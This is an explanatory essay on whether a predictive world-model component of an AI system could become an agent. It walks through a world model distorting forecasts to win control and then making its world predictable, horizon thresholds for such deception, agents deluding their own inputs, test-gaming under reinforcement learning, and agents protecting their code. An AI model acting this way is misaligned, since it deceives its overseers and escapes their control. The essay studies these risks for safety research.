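# Whether a knowledge-gathering part of an AI system could become an agent with its own goal

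## What an epistemic subsystem is and what it would mean for it to have a goal

An AI system that acts in the world must form a picture of how things are and how they are likely to turn out, and use that picture to choose actions. The part that forms the picture is its epistemic subsystem, and the part that chooses actions is its instrumental subsystem. The most common kind of epistemic subsystem is a predictor, a model trained to forecast something accurately, such as the next frame from a camera, the next word of a text, or the reward that an action will bring. A predictor seems harmless because training rewards only accuracy. Some AI safety researchers have asked whether an epistemic subsystem could nevertheless become an agent and steer the system, or the world, towards a goal of its own.

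The question builds on a two-part design described by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. They published it in a 2018 blog post, *Subsystem Alignment*, and again in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* describes an epistemic subsystem that "just wants accurate beliefs" and an instrumental subsystem that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design and say that treating the two parts as separate agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic".

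The distinction is worth drawing mostly because parts that work at cross purposes are hard to avoid, especially when nobody designed the parts deliberately. A part exists to make a big problem smaller, so its goal can't include the whole system's purpose. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a machine for building houses that sets up a sub-agent to build stairs. If the sub-agent's only goal is to build stairs, it will sooner or later build them at the expense of the house. Accuracy is a reduced goal of the same kind. It has the further weakness that "be accurate" and "get a good score for accuracy" are different instructions that usually produce the same behaviour.

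Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* that the argument assumes parts with long-term goals. People pursue subgoals all the time without this trouble. When writing a post, Shah aims to make it good, but spends a limited time on it, uses normal methods, and does not recheck every word for small improvements. A part that works within limits like these has much less reason to work against the rest of the system. So besides whether the epistemic subsystem has a goal, it matters what sort of goal it is and what the subsystem can do to pursue it.

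### Map and territory in a warehouse robot

A robot that collects parcels in a warehouse might have an epistemic subsystem, its world model, and an instrumental subsystem, its planner. The world model is a neural network that has learned from past runs to predict the outcome of each action. The planner runs candidate actions through the world model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

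Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to change to fit the world, as a surveyor corrects a map to match the ground, while desires move people to change the world to fit them, as a builder changes the ground to match a blueprint. An epistemic subsystem ought to have only the direction of fit that beliefs have.

The score used in training doesn't distinguish between changing the forecast to fit the outcome and changing the outcome to fit the forecast. If the score is the squared error, (forecast − outcome)², moving either one towards the other lowers it by the same amount. Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) treats this as a puzzle, because people who optimise for truth do so "only in one direction", yet the loss function they would write down to define accuracy doesn't specify which direction is allowed. Whatever keeps a predictor adjusting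 its forecasts rather than the outcomes must come from the way the training works or from the predictor's lack of any means to influence outcomes.

### Optimisers and agents

The base objective is the measure by which training selects a model. For the world model, it is prediction error. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term, distinguishes what a system has been optimised *for* from what it optimises. Under its definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything itself.

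Training is an optimiser by this standard, because it searches possible settings of a network's weights. The network it finds may itself run a search, with an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa*, Greek for below, as the opposite of *meta*). Its objective is whatever happened to work in training, not something a person wrote down, and it can later diverge from the base objective, the one that training optimises for. In their toy case, a maze-running agent earns reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

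Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean the whole network, considered as an algorithm, and warn against reading it as a small agent that emerges somewhere inside the network. If training turned the robot's world model into a mesa-optimiser, the world model as a whole would have the objective.

An optimiser need not be an agent, though. A routine that fits a straight line to points on a graph might try a slope and an intercept, measure the error, adjust them and try again. This is a search, so the routine is an optimiser. But it takes the points as fixed, and it would return the same line whatever effect the line later had. A thermostat acts on a room to hold it near a target temperature, but it doesn't search. A chess program does both, since it searches through possible moves and picks one for what it will lead to.

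Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) sorts these cases into two clusters. Selection means trying out options and keeping the best, as the line-fitting routine does. Control means steering along the single path that actually happens, as a thermostat or a guided missile does. The best known way to build a strong controller is to put selection inside it. The warehouse robot works this way, searching its model for a good plan and then carrying it out. Demski thinks such a controller is clearly agent-like, but suspects that some systems are agent-like without doing any search. If that is right, checking predictors for a search process could miss one that steers by cruder means.

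*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that does not depend on finding a search process. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it fails the test because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. The paper's main example is a mouse on three squares of slippery floor. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, so choosing right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changed to 0.1, the two figures would swap, and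 a mouse that knew about the change would go left.

The same method can show what the mouse wants. If we cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, changes in how slippery the floor is no longer affect its choice. This shows that the mouse's position mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

The thermostat gives a less obvious result. Rewire the heater so that it cools the room, and the thermostat carries on exactly as before, so on its own it fails the test. Its designers, had they known, would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that learn from reward: the training process is an agent, while the finished policy, with its weights frozen, in general is not. For a predictor this leaves two suspects, the trained model and the training that shapes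 it. (A frozen model could still pass if news of the change reached it as an input and it worked out a new answer from that.)

### A predictor that would pass the test

*Discovering Agents* includes a worked example very similar to Demski and Garrabrant's sketch. The example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic, an epistemic subsystem, estimates the reward of each possible action, and the actor, an instrumental subsystem, takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's score is the negative of the squared difference between its estimate for that action and the reward received.

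The warehouse robot can be described in this form. The world model estimates how many parcels the robot will collect in the next hour in each of two aisles, and the planner picks the aisle with the higher estimate. People working in aisle A get in the way, so the robot collects either 0 or 20 parcels there, with equal probability. In aisle B it always collects 5. If the model reports the true averages, 10 and 5, the planner picks A, and the estimate is off by 10 every time, for a squared error of 100. If the model instead reports 0 for A, the planner picks B, where the estimate of 5 has zero error. The robot now collects half as many parcels on average, and nobody checks the false estimate for A because the robot never goes there.

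A bad estimate of aisle A might simply be a mistake. One can test this by moving the people to the other aisle, so that A yields a steady 10 and B now yields 0 or 10, and giving the model this information. If the model was steering the robot towards predictable places, it will now report 10 for aisle A, because a false report would no longer help it do so, whereas a model that was simply wrong will keep reporting 0.

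The method of Kenton and colleagues classifies the critic as an agent with accuracy as its utility because the critic's estimates adapt to the facts so as to reduce error. It would classify any predictor the same way if the predictor were considered together with its training and its score were counted among the variables, so the label alone is no cause for concern. The present question is whether the predictor also adapts its output to how that output affects the outcome. In the warehouse, that would mean giving a worse estimate of aisle A to bring about an easier hour in aisle B.

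The answer also depends on how much detail the model of the system includes. The actor and critic are two agents with different utilities in a detailed model, but a single agent pursuing reward in a coarse one. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate, but a description in between can mislead. They credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out that one could reasonably model the critic as the only agent and the actor as mere machinery. Applying standard incentive analysis to that model leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. A safety argument may contain the same mistake if it considers only the epistemic part and relies on there being no path from that part's output to the world.

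### Robustness to relative scale

In the warehouse example, the planner accepts whatever the world model reports. This is a good design only as long as the model can't work out what the planner will do with its estimates. Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018), which predates the sketch, names this kind of weakness. It calls a design robust to relative scale if the design does not depend on its parts being about equally capable. Its example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them. If the suggester is much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit whatever the checker is bad at noticing.

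Either part can be too strong for the other. A planner that is too strong for its world model will search so many routes that it finds one that looks good only because the model is wrong, such as a short cut through a glass door that the model doesn't represent. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a case like this one and mention an overly strong epistemic part only in a one-line footnote, which says that it could also turn out badly. They don't think a lack of robustness rules out a proposal, but it does mean that the designer needs a strong reason to think the parts will stay in balance. There may sometimes be such a reason, since parts trained together by the same method may well improve at similar rates.

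The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models for a living, offers a different kind of reassurance in response to *Subsystem Alignment*. One of those models only chooses which items from a list to show a user. Nostalgebraist argues that if a superhuman intelligence replaced it but could still only choose items from that list, not much could go wrong. This seems right for many components. It is less reassuring about a world model, because the planner uses the world model for everything it does, which gives the world model many ways to influence the plans.

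### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who worry about a system's picture of the world may have any of four different failures in mind.

In the failure that Demski and Garrabrant drew, the instrumental part fools the epistemic part. For instance, the planner discovers that taping a photograph of a full parcel bin over the camera raises the model's estimate of how well things are going. This is similar to wireheading, where a system that learns from a reward signal takes control of the signal instead of doing the task. Shah thought the real fault in the sketch was that the epistemic part doesn't see the agent's actions. A model with a record of the robot covering its own lens would have good reason to discount the photograph.

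An epistemic subsystem can also do harm without being an agent. A world model trained without data on ice may predict that a robot can cross it safely, and the robot falls. Or the model may underrate an aisle by chance, so the planner avoids it and the model never gets the data that would correct the error. From outside, such errors can look just like steering, and they may do as much damage, but the model's output doesn't change when the consequences of that output change.

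The two remaining failures, in which the epistemic subsystem really is an agent, are the subject here. In one, it pursues the target its designers gave it, accuracy, by acting on the world. The aisle example is of this kind, and a cruder case is any learner that controls its own experiments and values only knowledge. David Manheim, another commenter on the post, imagined a self-driving car that doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour usually injures or usually kills. The car should not hit pedestrians to find out.

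In the other case, the part pursues an accidental target that correlated with accuracy during training, as redness did with doors in the maze. If the quiet aisles in the training runs also happened to be dim, a world model might skew its estimates to send the robot to dim places, even where its forecasts are worse. A goal of accuracy is easier to guard against because a part that has it will push towards a more predictable world, so an engineer at least knows where to look, whereas an accidental target could be almost anything. Garrabrant expected accidental targets to be much more likely.

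## Garrabrant's argument that a world-modelling part could take over, and his doubts about it

In *Subsystem Alignment*, Demski and Garrabrant gave no example of an epistemic subsystem that was too strong, and a reader called Pattern asked in the comments how that could be a bad thing. A stronger planner has more ways to fool its world model, but a stronger world model sounds like an improvement. The text of the post published by MIRI, their institute, partially answers this by comparing the subsystems to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes fake images, for instance, and another tries to tell them from real ones. If either network gets too strong, training can fail because there is nothing left to learn from the contest. This comparison only shows how learning could break down, whereas Garrabrant's reply to Pattern described how the epistemic subsystem could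 take over.

### How the takeover would go

Garrabrant asks Pattern to view the epistemic subsystem as a superintelligent agent that controls the map and whose goal is to make the map match the territory. The argument depends mostly on this assumption. An agent with that goal could correct the map or change the territory to match it, but at first it can only correct the map, because that is all it controls.

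But other parts of the system read the map. The planner uses it to choose actions, and people may consult it, so the subsystem can influence events through what it puts there. It first makes the map differ slightly from what it believes, in a way that will lead readers to give the subsystem more control. This makes the map less accurate in the short term. The readers then hand over the control, which might be extra computing power or charge of some machinery (Garrabrant doesn't specify). The subsystem uses this control to make the territory more predictable. As Garrabrant puts it, "If your goal is to minimize surprise, you should destroy all the surprising things." The map then becomes more accurate than honest mapping could have made it.

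Another commenter, bfinn, compared subsystems to middle managers in a company who have their own agendas and alter the information that passes through them. A forecasting department might exaggerate next year's shortage to get a bigger budget, accepting that the forecast will look poor afterwards.

In Garrabrant's story, the subsystem distorts its map only to gain control. Once it has control, it no longer needs the distortion, so it goes back to forecasting honestly, and very accurately. An engineer who judged it by accuracy alone would be most satisfied with it after the takeover.

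### What designers would ask for instead

Garrabrant adds that nobody would build an epistemic subsystem like this. A more realistic goal is a map that matches the territory better than any other map in a given class, or better than any small modification of itself. The second version resembles how neural networks learn, by making small changes to their weights that reduce the error.

A relative goal seems to remove the reason for interfering with the world. In the crowded warehouse aisle, the robot has an even chance of collecting 0 or 20 parcels. Suppose the class contains two forecasting rules, "always say 10" and "always say 0". Their average squared errors are 100 and 200, so the first rule leads by 100. If someone clears the people out and the robot collects a steady 10, the errors fall to 0 and 100, and the lead is still 100. Making the aisle predictable reduces both rules' errors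 by the same amount, so the first rule gains no advantage. A map that someone distorted to win control would do even worse, because it would immediately score below the undistorted version.

Designers who search for a good map can select candidates only by their results. Garrabrant's point is that at small scales, the relative goal (the best map in its class) can't be distinguished from the absolute goal (a perfect match with the territory). A candidate too weak or too confined to affect the territory can match it only by drawing a better map, so both goals lead to the same forecasts. The search may therefore select a candidate with the absolute goal, and the designers will find out only when it gains some means of acting on the world. Demski and Garrabrant's post describes the general problem as getting a subsystem that is too small to carry the system's entire goal to do its task, and not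 merely to persuade the rest of the system that it is doing so. When the task is accuracy, the subsystem can also go wrong by making the territory easier to map.

### Why Garrabrant called it unrealistic

Garrabrant then called the whole story "pretty unrealistic". He thought a system that goes wrong is much more likely to "go off in a random direction". The takeover would happen only if the part that gains too much power is the one the programmers put there to model the world, and if that part stably pursues what they told it to.

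The post gives a reason to share this doubt. An optimiser that training produces has to simplify its problem, so its objective will tend to be a useful rule of thumb that differs from the base objective. If the base objective is to make pizza, the new optimiser's objective may be to knead dough. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans want many things that are only correlated with it.

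Choosing accuracy as an AI system's goal can lead to disaster only if someone first gets the system to adopt a goal that its designers chose and to keep that goal as it becomes more capable. Learning how to do this is a large part of what AI safety researchers are working on. This is why Garrabrant thought people would "need to understand a lot more" before they could run into the problem.

His doubt is about which goal the subsystem would have, so it gives little reassurance about takeovers in general. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers the objection that any sufficiently capable system with a persistent goal will tend to seek resources and self-preservation, even if that goal is accuracy. If that is right, a world model with an accidental goal, such as sending the robot to dim aisles, could also distort the map to gain control, and would differ from Garrabrant's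 agent only in what it did afterwards.

Researchers have not yet reached the understanding that Garrabrant had in mind. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, still lists defining "goal" precisely enough to measure an AI system's goals as future work. Researchers can measure how hard a task must be before a system fails about half the time, but that measures its ability. Without a way to measure goals, designers would struggle to confirm that a subsystem had the goal they intended, let alone that it would keep it. Yet AI systems do take on goals. According to *Math for AI safety*, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face in July 2026, and they got it from another AI agent rather than a human.

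There are two reasons to think Garrabrant's doubt is too strong. First, as he points out himself, a search can find things that nobody understands. Designers might therefore produce an accuracy-seeking agent by luck, even though producing one reliably would take much greater understanding. Second, accuracy may be an unusually easy goal to instil. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, argues that predictive models present the easiest known problem of inner alignment (getting a trained model to pursue the base objective and not some substitute), because the prediction objective is so simple. If so, "a random direction" is a better guess for AI systems in general than for pure predictors. Whether training for accuracy tends to produce such a goal is a separate question.

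### Five conditions for the failure

The steps of the takeover depend on five conditions.

1. The subsystem searches over its outputs. To distort the map it must consider forecasts other than its best guess and choose one of them for some further reason. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists a model that searches and chooses its prediction by expected score as the first of four ways in which predictors could come to exploit their influence. Another of the four is selection by something other than gradient descent, such as economic competition. That could favour predictors that happen to manipulate, even if none of them searched for a way to do it, so search may not be strictly necessary.

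2. Its horizon extends beyond the current prediction. The distortion makes the present forecast worse, and only a subsystem that gives weight to later forecasts has a reason to accept that.

3. It has influence on what is scored. The takeover needs this twice over: the map must reach somebody who can grant control, and the control must extend to things that the subsystem will later have to forecast. Much of what people call predictive training doesn't meet this condition, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). A language model that learns by guessing the next word of an old text can't change the word, because somebody wrote it years ago. Byrnes calls this "postdiction".

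4. It is aware of that influence. A forecast can change the world by accident, but the subsystem in Garrabrant's story picks the distortion *because* its readers will respond to it. Byrnes thinks this is the line to defend. A predictor that searches through ways of processing its data is just a more complicated predictor, and the danger begins when it takes some step because of the effects that step will have outside the computation. Byrnes sees nothing in the training of a postdictive learner that would push it over this line, but offers that as a hunch.

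5. It has a stable target. The subsystem pays for control at one time and benefits from it at another. If its target changes in between, it will use the control for something else, or not at all.

Of the five conditions, influence is the easiest for engineers to check, because they decide who reads the forecasts and what those readers may do. The other four depend mostly on what happens inside the subsystem. A subsystem could meet all five even if its target were something accidental rather than accuracy.

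### A worked example

Suppose the warehouse robot works only in the crowded aisle, and once a day the world model forecasts how many parcels it will collect in the next hour. Half the time the robot collects none, and half the time it collects 20. An honest forecast of 10 is therefore always off by 10, which gives a squared error of 100, while a forecast of 0 has an average squared error of 200.

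After five days of forecasts of 0, the managers decide that the aisle is too crowded and give the world model control of the gate that lets people in. It keeps the gate shut, so people who need something from the aisle can no longer get it. The robot's hauls become steadier, and the squared error falls to 20 a day.

Over *H* days, honest forecasting has a total error of 100*H*. If *H* is at least 5, distortion has a total error of 5 × 200 + 20(*H* − 5), or 900 + 20*H*. Distortion has the lower total when 100*H* > 900 + 20*H*, which means *H* > 11.25.

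| Days that count towards the score | Total error, honest | Total error, distorting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 1,100 | 1,120 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,140 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

A world model with an 11-day horizon will therefore be honest, but one with a 12-day horizon won't be, although both have the same target and the same information. There is a similar threshold if the model looks ahead without limit but gives each day a fixed fraction *g* of the weight of the day before. Distortion loses it 100 on each of the first five days and gains it 80 on every later day. The weighted losses and gains balance when *g*⁵ = 100/180, which makes *g* about 0.89. Above that value, the gains from distortion exceed the losses.

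All of this assumes that the managers will be deceived. If the model puts the chance of that at *p*, and would return to honest forecasts after a failure, it needs a horizon longer than 5 + 6.25/*p* days. For a one in ten chance, that is 67.5 days. If the model doesn't know its forecasts can affect the gate, *p* is effectively zero and no horizon is long enough. The formula also makes distortion look more worthwhile than it may be, because managers who saw the error double might well retrain the model.

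On the other hand, Garrabrant wrote of only *slightly* modifying the map, and slight distortions add very little error. With squared error, a forecast of 8 instead of 10 adds only 4 a day. If five days of such forecasts were enough to gain control of the gate, they would add 20 in total, and the first day of control would reduce the error by more than that. How far ahead the model must look depends heavily on how small a distortion its readers will act on.

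*Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* discusses a similar trade-off in a case by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and *n* more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, they will all come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, a die roll gives them an even chance of coming out. Measured by squared error, the false belief adds 1 to her total error, while an even chance adds 0.25 for each child in the summerhouse. With more than four children there, she would be more accurate overall if she believed that there was no child in front of her.

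Most people would call that irrational whatever the number of children. They think of a belief as an answer to one question, so improving other beliefs doesn't excuse getting that one wrong. In *Myopia Mythology*, Demski later described world models in the same way, as trying to answer each question individually, as well as they can. A subsystem that worked like this would refuse the trade in the warehouse however capable it became. Garrabrant's agent instead treats accuracy as a total to maximise.

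### Would a time limit prevent it?

Shah's objection to *Subsystem Alignment*, that people pursue subgoals within limits, bears on this choice of horizon. But limiting how long a subsystem works would not be enough to prevent the takeover, because a subsystem that must stop after an hour could still choose its output for the effect it will have next year. The limit has to apply to how late a result can come and still count toward the subsystem's goal.

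Shah also mentioned restricting the set of actions and preferring "normal" strategies, with anything new judged by the person's overall goals. That last safeguard works less well here, because the rest of the system would use the map to judge whether an unusual forecast serves its overall goals, and the subsystem has distorted the map.

Years later Shah was the senior author of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that turns the limit on results into a training method. The method modifies ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits an action with its immediate reward and the rewards that follow. Instead, an action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, which must be made without seeing what the action leads to. The researchers prove that an agent with this objective has an incentive to control its present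 state, reward and approval, but no incentive to control any later state or reward.

One of their experiments is structured much like Garrabrant's takeover. A language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them, so its first step affected the score for its second. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this, and although its measured scores were lower, its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

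Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It removes the reward for long schemes, but a model that had acquired a long-range aim in some other way might still pursue it. An agent could also still try to manipulate the overseer, or take a single action that earns a high reward it doesn't deserve. Agents trained this way won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems.

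This last gap is serious for a predictor, because some distortions raise its score immediately and are never penalised. Hudson gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. An adviser predicts the chance of a good outcome for each of two actions, and a decision-maker takes the action with the higher figure. The true chances are 50% and 25%. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, so its expected score is higher when the outcome is easier to predict. If the adviser is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If the adviser gives the first action only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody tests the false figure, because the decision-maker never takes the first action. The false estimate of the crowded aisle, which sent the robot to a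 quieter one, worked in the same way.

A short horizon therefore blocks the takeover that Garrabrant described, which requires an early sacrifice for a later reward. It doesn't protect against an adviser like Hudson's, which needs to look ahead only as far as the current decision. To be safe in that case too, a predictor would have to ignore how its answer affects the outcome it is scored on.

### Would more information help?

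Shah's other suggestion was to let the epistemic subsystem observe the agent's actions, to keep the planner from deceiving its world model. This could make the takeover Garrabrant describes more likely. A world model that observes the planner's response to every forecast can learn how its forecasts influence the planner, and the takeover requires that knowledge.

Byrnes's advice involves the same tension. Suppose people secretly watch a model's expectations about share prices and buy whenever it expects a rise. Their buying pushes the price up, so the model's predictions of a rise keep coming true, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes would either stop people acting on what they see or tell the model what they are doing, so that it can learn the real reason for the rise. Telling the model is probably right if it only forecasts, because this corrects an innocent error, but if the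 model already searched over its outputs with a long horizon, the same information would supply a missing condition.

A better safeguard against the takeover is for the readers to check the map. In the worked example, the managers had five days of visibly bad forecasts as evidence. Checking works best against large distortions that events will expose, and much less well against slight distortions or claims about actions that nobody takes.

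### Would a narrow output channel prevent it?

nostalgebraist's objection concerned influence. In ordinary engineering the measure that a model optimises often differs from what its builders want, and they usually manage, because it is easy to put a bound on the damage. The models don't live in "a messy physical world with porous boundaries". They control one output channel, and their builders can restrict that channel from outside. nostalgebraist saw no obvious reason why this should stop working when the component becomes very intelligent. A component can be easier to contain than a whole AI system, since its builders decide what its output affects, and its task may need very little input.

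Manheim replied that the discussion assumes designers can't pass the full objective to the subsystem. If they can't tell it enough, its goal will be wrong however capable it is, and limiting its output won't correct the goal. He also thought nostalgebraist's experience covered only the mildest cases of Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to stop being good once somebody optimises for them. Engineers can often correct for random error in a measure. This is much harder when the measure rests on a mistake about causes, and harder still when something is working against them.

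These are good reasons to expect the subsystem's goal to be wrong, but Manheim's reply doesn't refute nostalgebraist's claim that a wrong goal can do little harm through a narrow enough channel. That claim is convincing for a component that only picks items from a list to show to a user.

How narrow a channel is depends on how much its readers will do in response to what comes through it, and the size of the message is a poor guide to that. The world model in the warehouse sent one number a day, and it got control of the gate because the managers were willing to hand over control on the basis of that number. A rule that no forecast could change who operates the gate would have stopped it. Such a rule is easy to write for a gate but harder to write for a world model that a planner consults about everything, because the system is only useful if the planner acts on the forecasts. Filtering out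 dishonest forecasts would require recognising them, and Demski and Garrabrant warn in their post that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting those parts.

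## Formal models of agents that seek correct predictions or knowledge

Garrabrant imagined an agent whose goal is to make the map match the territory, but he didn't say exactly what quantity it would maximise. Seven years earlier, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) had specified two similar-sounding candidates, correct predictions and knowledge of the environment, and examined what an ideal agent would do with each. It argues that an agent seeking correct predictions would blind itself, while one seeking knowledge would keep observing its environment.

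### An ideal agent with a replaceable goal

The starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner. At each step, the agent takes an action *a* and the environment returns an observation *o*. The record of past actions and observations is the history *h*. The agent doesn't know what its environment is, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. Each program has a prior weight, written ρ, and in AIXI shorter programs get more weight. When a program's output doesn't match an observation, the agent discards that program.

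To choose an action at time *t*, the agent looks ahead using two rules:

value(*ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) × value(*hao*)

value(*h*) = *w*(*t*, |*h*|) × *u*(*h*) + maxₐ value(*ha*)

The first rule gives the value of taking action *a* after history *h*, averaged over the observations that might follow and weighted by their probabilities. The second gives the value of the resulting history, which is the utility *u* at that step, multiplied by a weight *w* for how much the step counts (|*h*| is the length of the history), plus the value of the best next action. The first rule also gives that last value, so the calculation runs forward step by step until the weights reach zero. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

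Only the utility function *u* and the weighting of future steps *w* define the agent's goal, so Ring and Orseau can change the goal without changing the agent's intelligence. Their prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 at each step where it predicts its observation correctly and 0 at every other step, and all steps up to a fixed horizon count equally. Their knowledge-seeking agent has a utility of −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total prior weight of the programs still consistent with its history. Its utility rises toward zero as it rules out programs. Only one step counts for this agent, a fixed distance ahead, so its goal is to know as much as possible at that step, regardless of how much it knows before then.

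A formula makes the prediction-seeker's predictions, always selecting the observation that the agent considers most probable. Because the agent doesn't choose its predictions, it can't distort its map as Garrabrant's subsystem does, and can improve its score only through its actions.

### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The photograph taped over the warehouse robot's camera is a crude example. In the model, every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent, and the box runs whatever program the agent included in its last action. At first, the box passes every observation on unchanged.

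Suppose a camera is about to show the agent three binary digits, one at a time. Eight programs remain, one for each possible sequence, and each has a weight of 1/8. The agent knows it has a delusion box, which can show it a 0 in place of the real digit. While the box is off, the agent predicts correctly half the time, and each digit rules out half of the remaining programs. When the box is on, the agent sees the 0 it asked for, so it always predicts correctly but rules out no programs.

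| Steps with the box on | Expected correct predictions | Knowledge-seeker's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 2 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |

The prediction-seeker leaves the box on for all three steps, and the knowledge-seeker leaves it off.

Ring and Orseau argue more generally that an agent can make fewer prediction errors by using a delusion box than by learning everything about its world. If a program of weight ρ(*q*) generates the world, an ideal predictor makes about −log ρ(*q*) errors while learning it, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. For a program 1,000 bits long, that could mean 1,000 errors. But many programs contain a delusion box, and their combined weight is greater than that of the true program alone, so the agent needs fewer errors to become confident that the box exists. It can then avoid the remaining errors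 by using the box to feed itself a predictable sequence.

In a world that follows a fixed program, the box prevents only a limited number of errors, since an agent that kept watching the world would eventually learn the program and stop making mistakes. The prediction-seeker uses the box anyway because it has no other goal to weigh against those errors. A modest second goal might be enough to keep it watching the world. If the world contains real randomness, though, the number of errors the box prevents keeps growing, and a longer horizon makes the box more attractive.

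An ordinary reinforcement learner also uses the box, to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. It can overwrite the reward and still receive its other observations, whereas the prediction-seeker has to overwrite everything it would otherwise have to predict.

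The knowledge-seeker gains almost nothing from the box. It already knows what it has told the box to show, so the display can't help it distinguish between programs that contain a box. It might try the box to confirm that the box exists, but it must then turn the box off to learn anything else. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that, unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He thought seeking knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with that property, but he wasn't sure.

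The formal claim is only that the knowledge-seeker won't use the box *consistently*, and it applies only to an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn its environment to end up behaving the same way.

### Noise and knowledge

The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic worlds. In worlds with randomness, it may mistake noise for information and, as Orseau said in the MIRI interview, "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He agreed that one could also call this self-delusion.

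Suppose an agent can watch tosses of a coin that it knows to be fair, or open an envelope that it is 90% sure contains a 1 and not a 0. The next toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the envelope's contents have 0.47 bits. An agent that seeks unpredictable observations will therefore watch the coin. One that seeks to change its beliefs about which world it is in will open the envelope, because the tosses give it no information about that and the envelope gives 0.47 bits on average. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent of this second kind and shows that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

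The first kind of agent can go wrong even when nothing it observes is random. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two equally likely worlds and two actions. The first action would reveal which world the agent is in, but 90% of the time the world ends before the agent sees anything. The second reveals nothing, and the world ends half the time. One version of the entropy formula gives the first action a value of 0.43 and the second a value of 0.5, so the agent chooses the action that teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to leave out the chance that the world ends corrects the mistake.

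Seeking knowledge is quite different from seeking the ability to predict. Orseau warned in an interview that an agent seeking the ability to predict might jump into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did, because it could then predict perfectly. Designers who asked an epistemic subsystem for accurate beliefs would need to specify whether they wanted it to make few errors about what it observes or to learn a lot about its environment.

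### When the environment can alter the agent

So far, nothing can harm the agent. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. Each action now includes a program for the box, a move in the world, and a proposal for the agent's next code. The environment then returns an observation and the code that will actually run. The agent is now mortal in the sense that it can lose the ability to pursue its goal.

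For comparison, they define a survival agent, which has a utility of 1 at every step where its original code is intact. They then consider a reinforcement learner whose code the environment can replace only with that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to show no reward. The box delivers the maximum reward while the original code runs and none once the simpleton takes over, so the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

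The prediction-seeker also needs to survive, because in its case the simpleton lets the real observations through and the errors return. It must protect its code to keep the box on, but it can't see threats while the box is on. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma", since the agent has to look at the world to live longer but makes errors whenever it looks.

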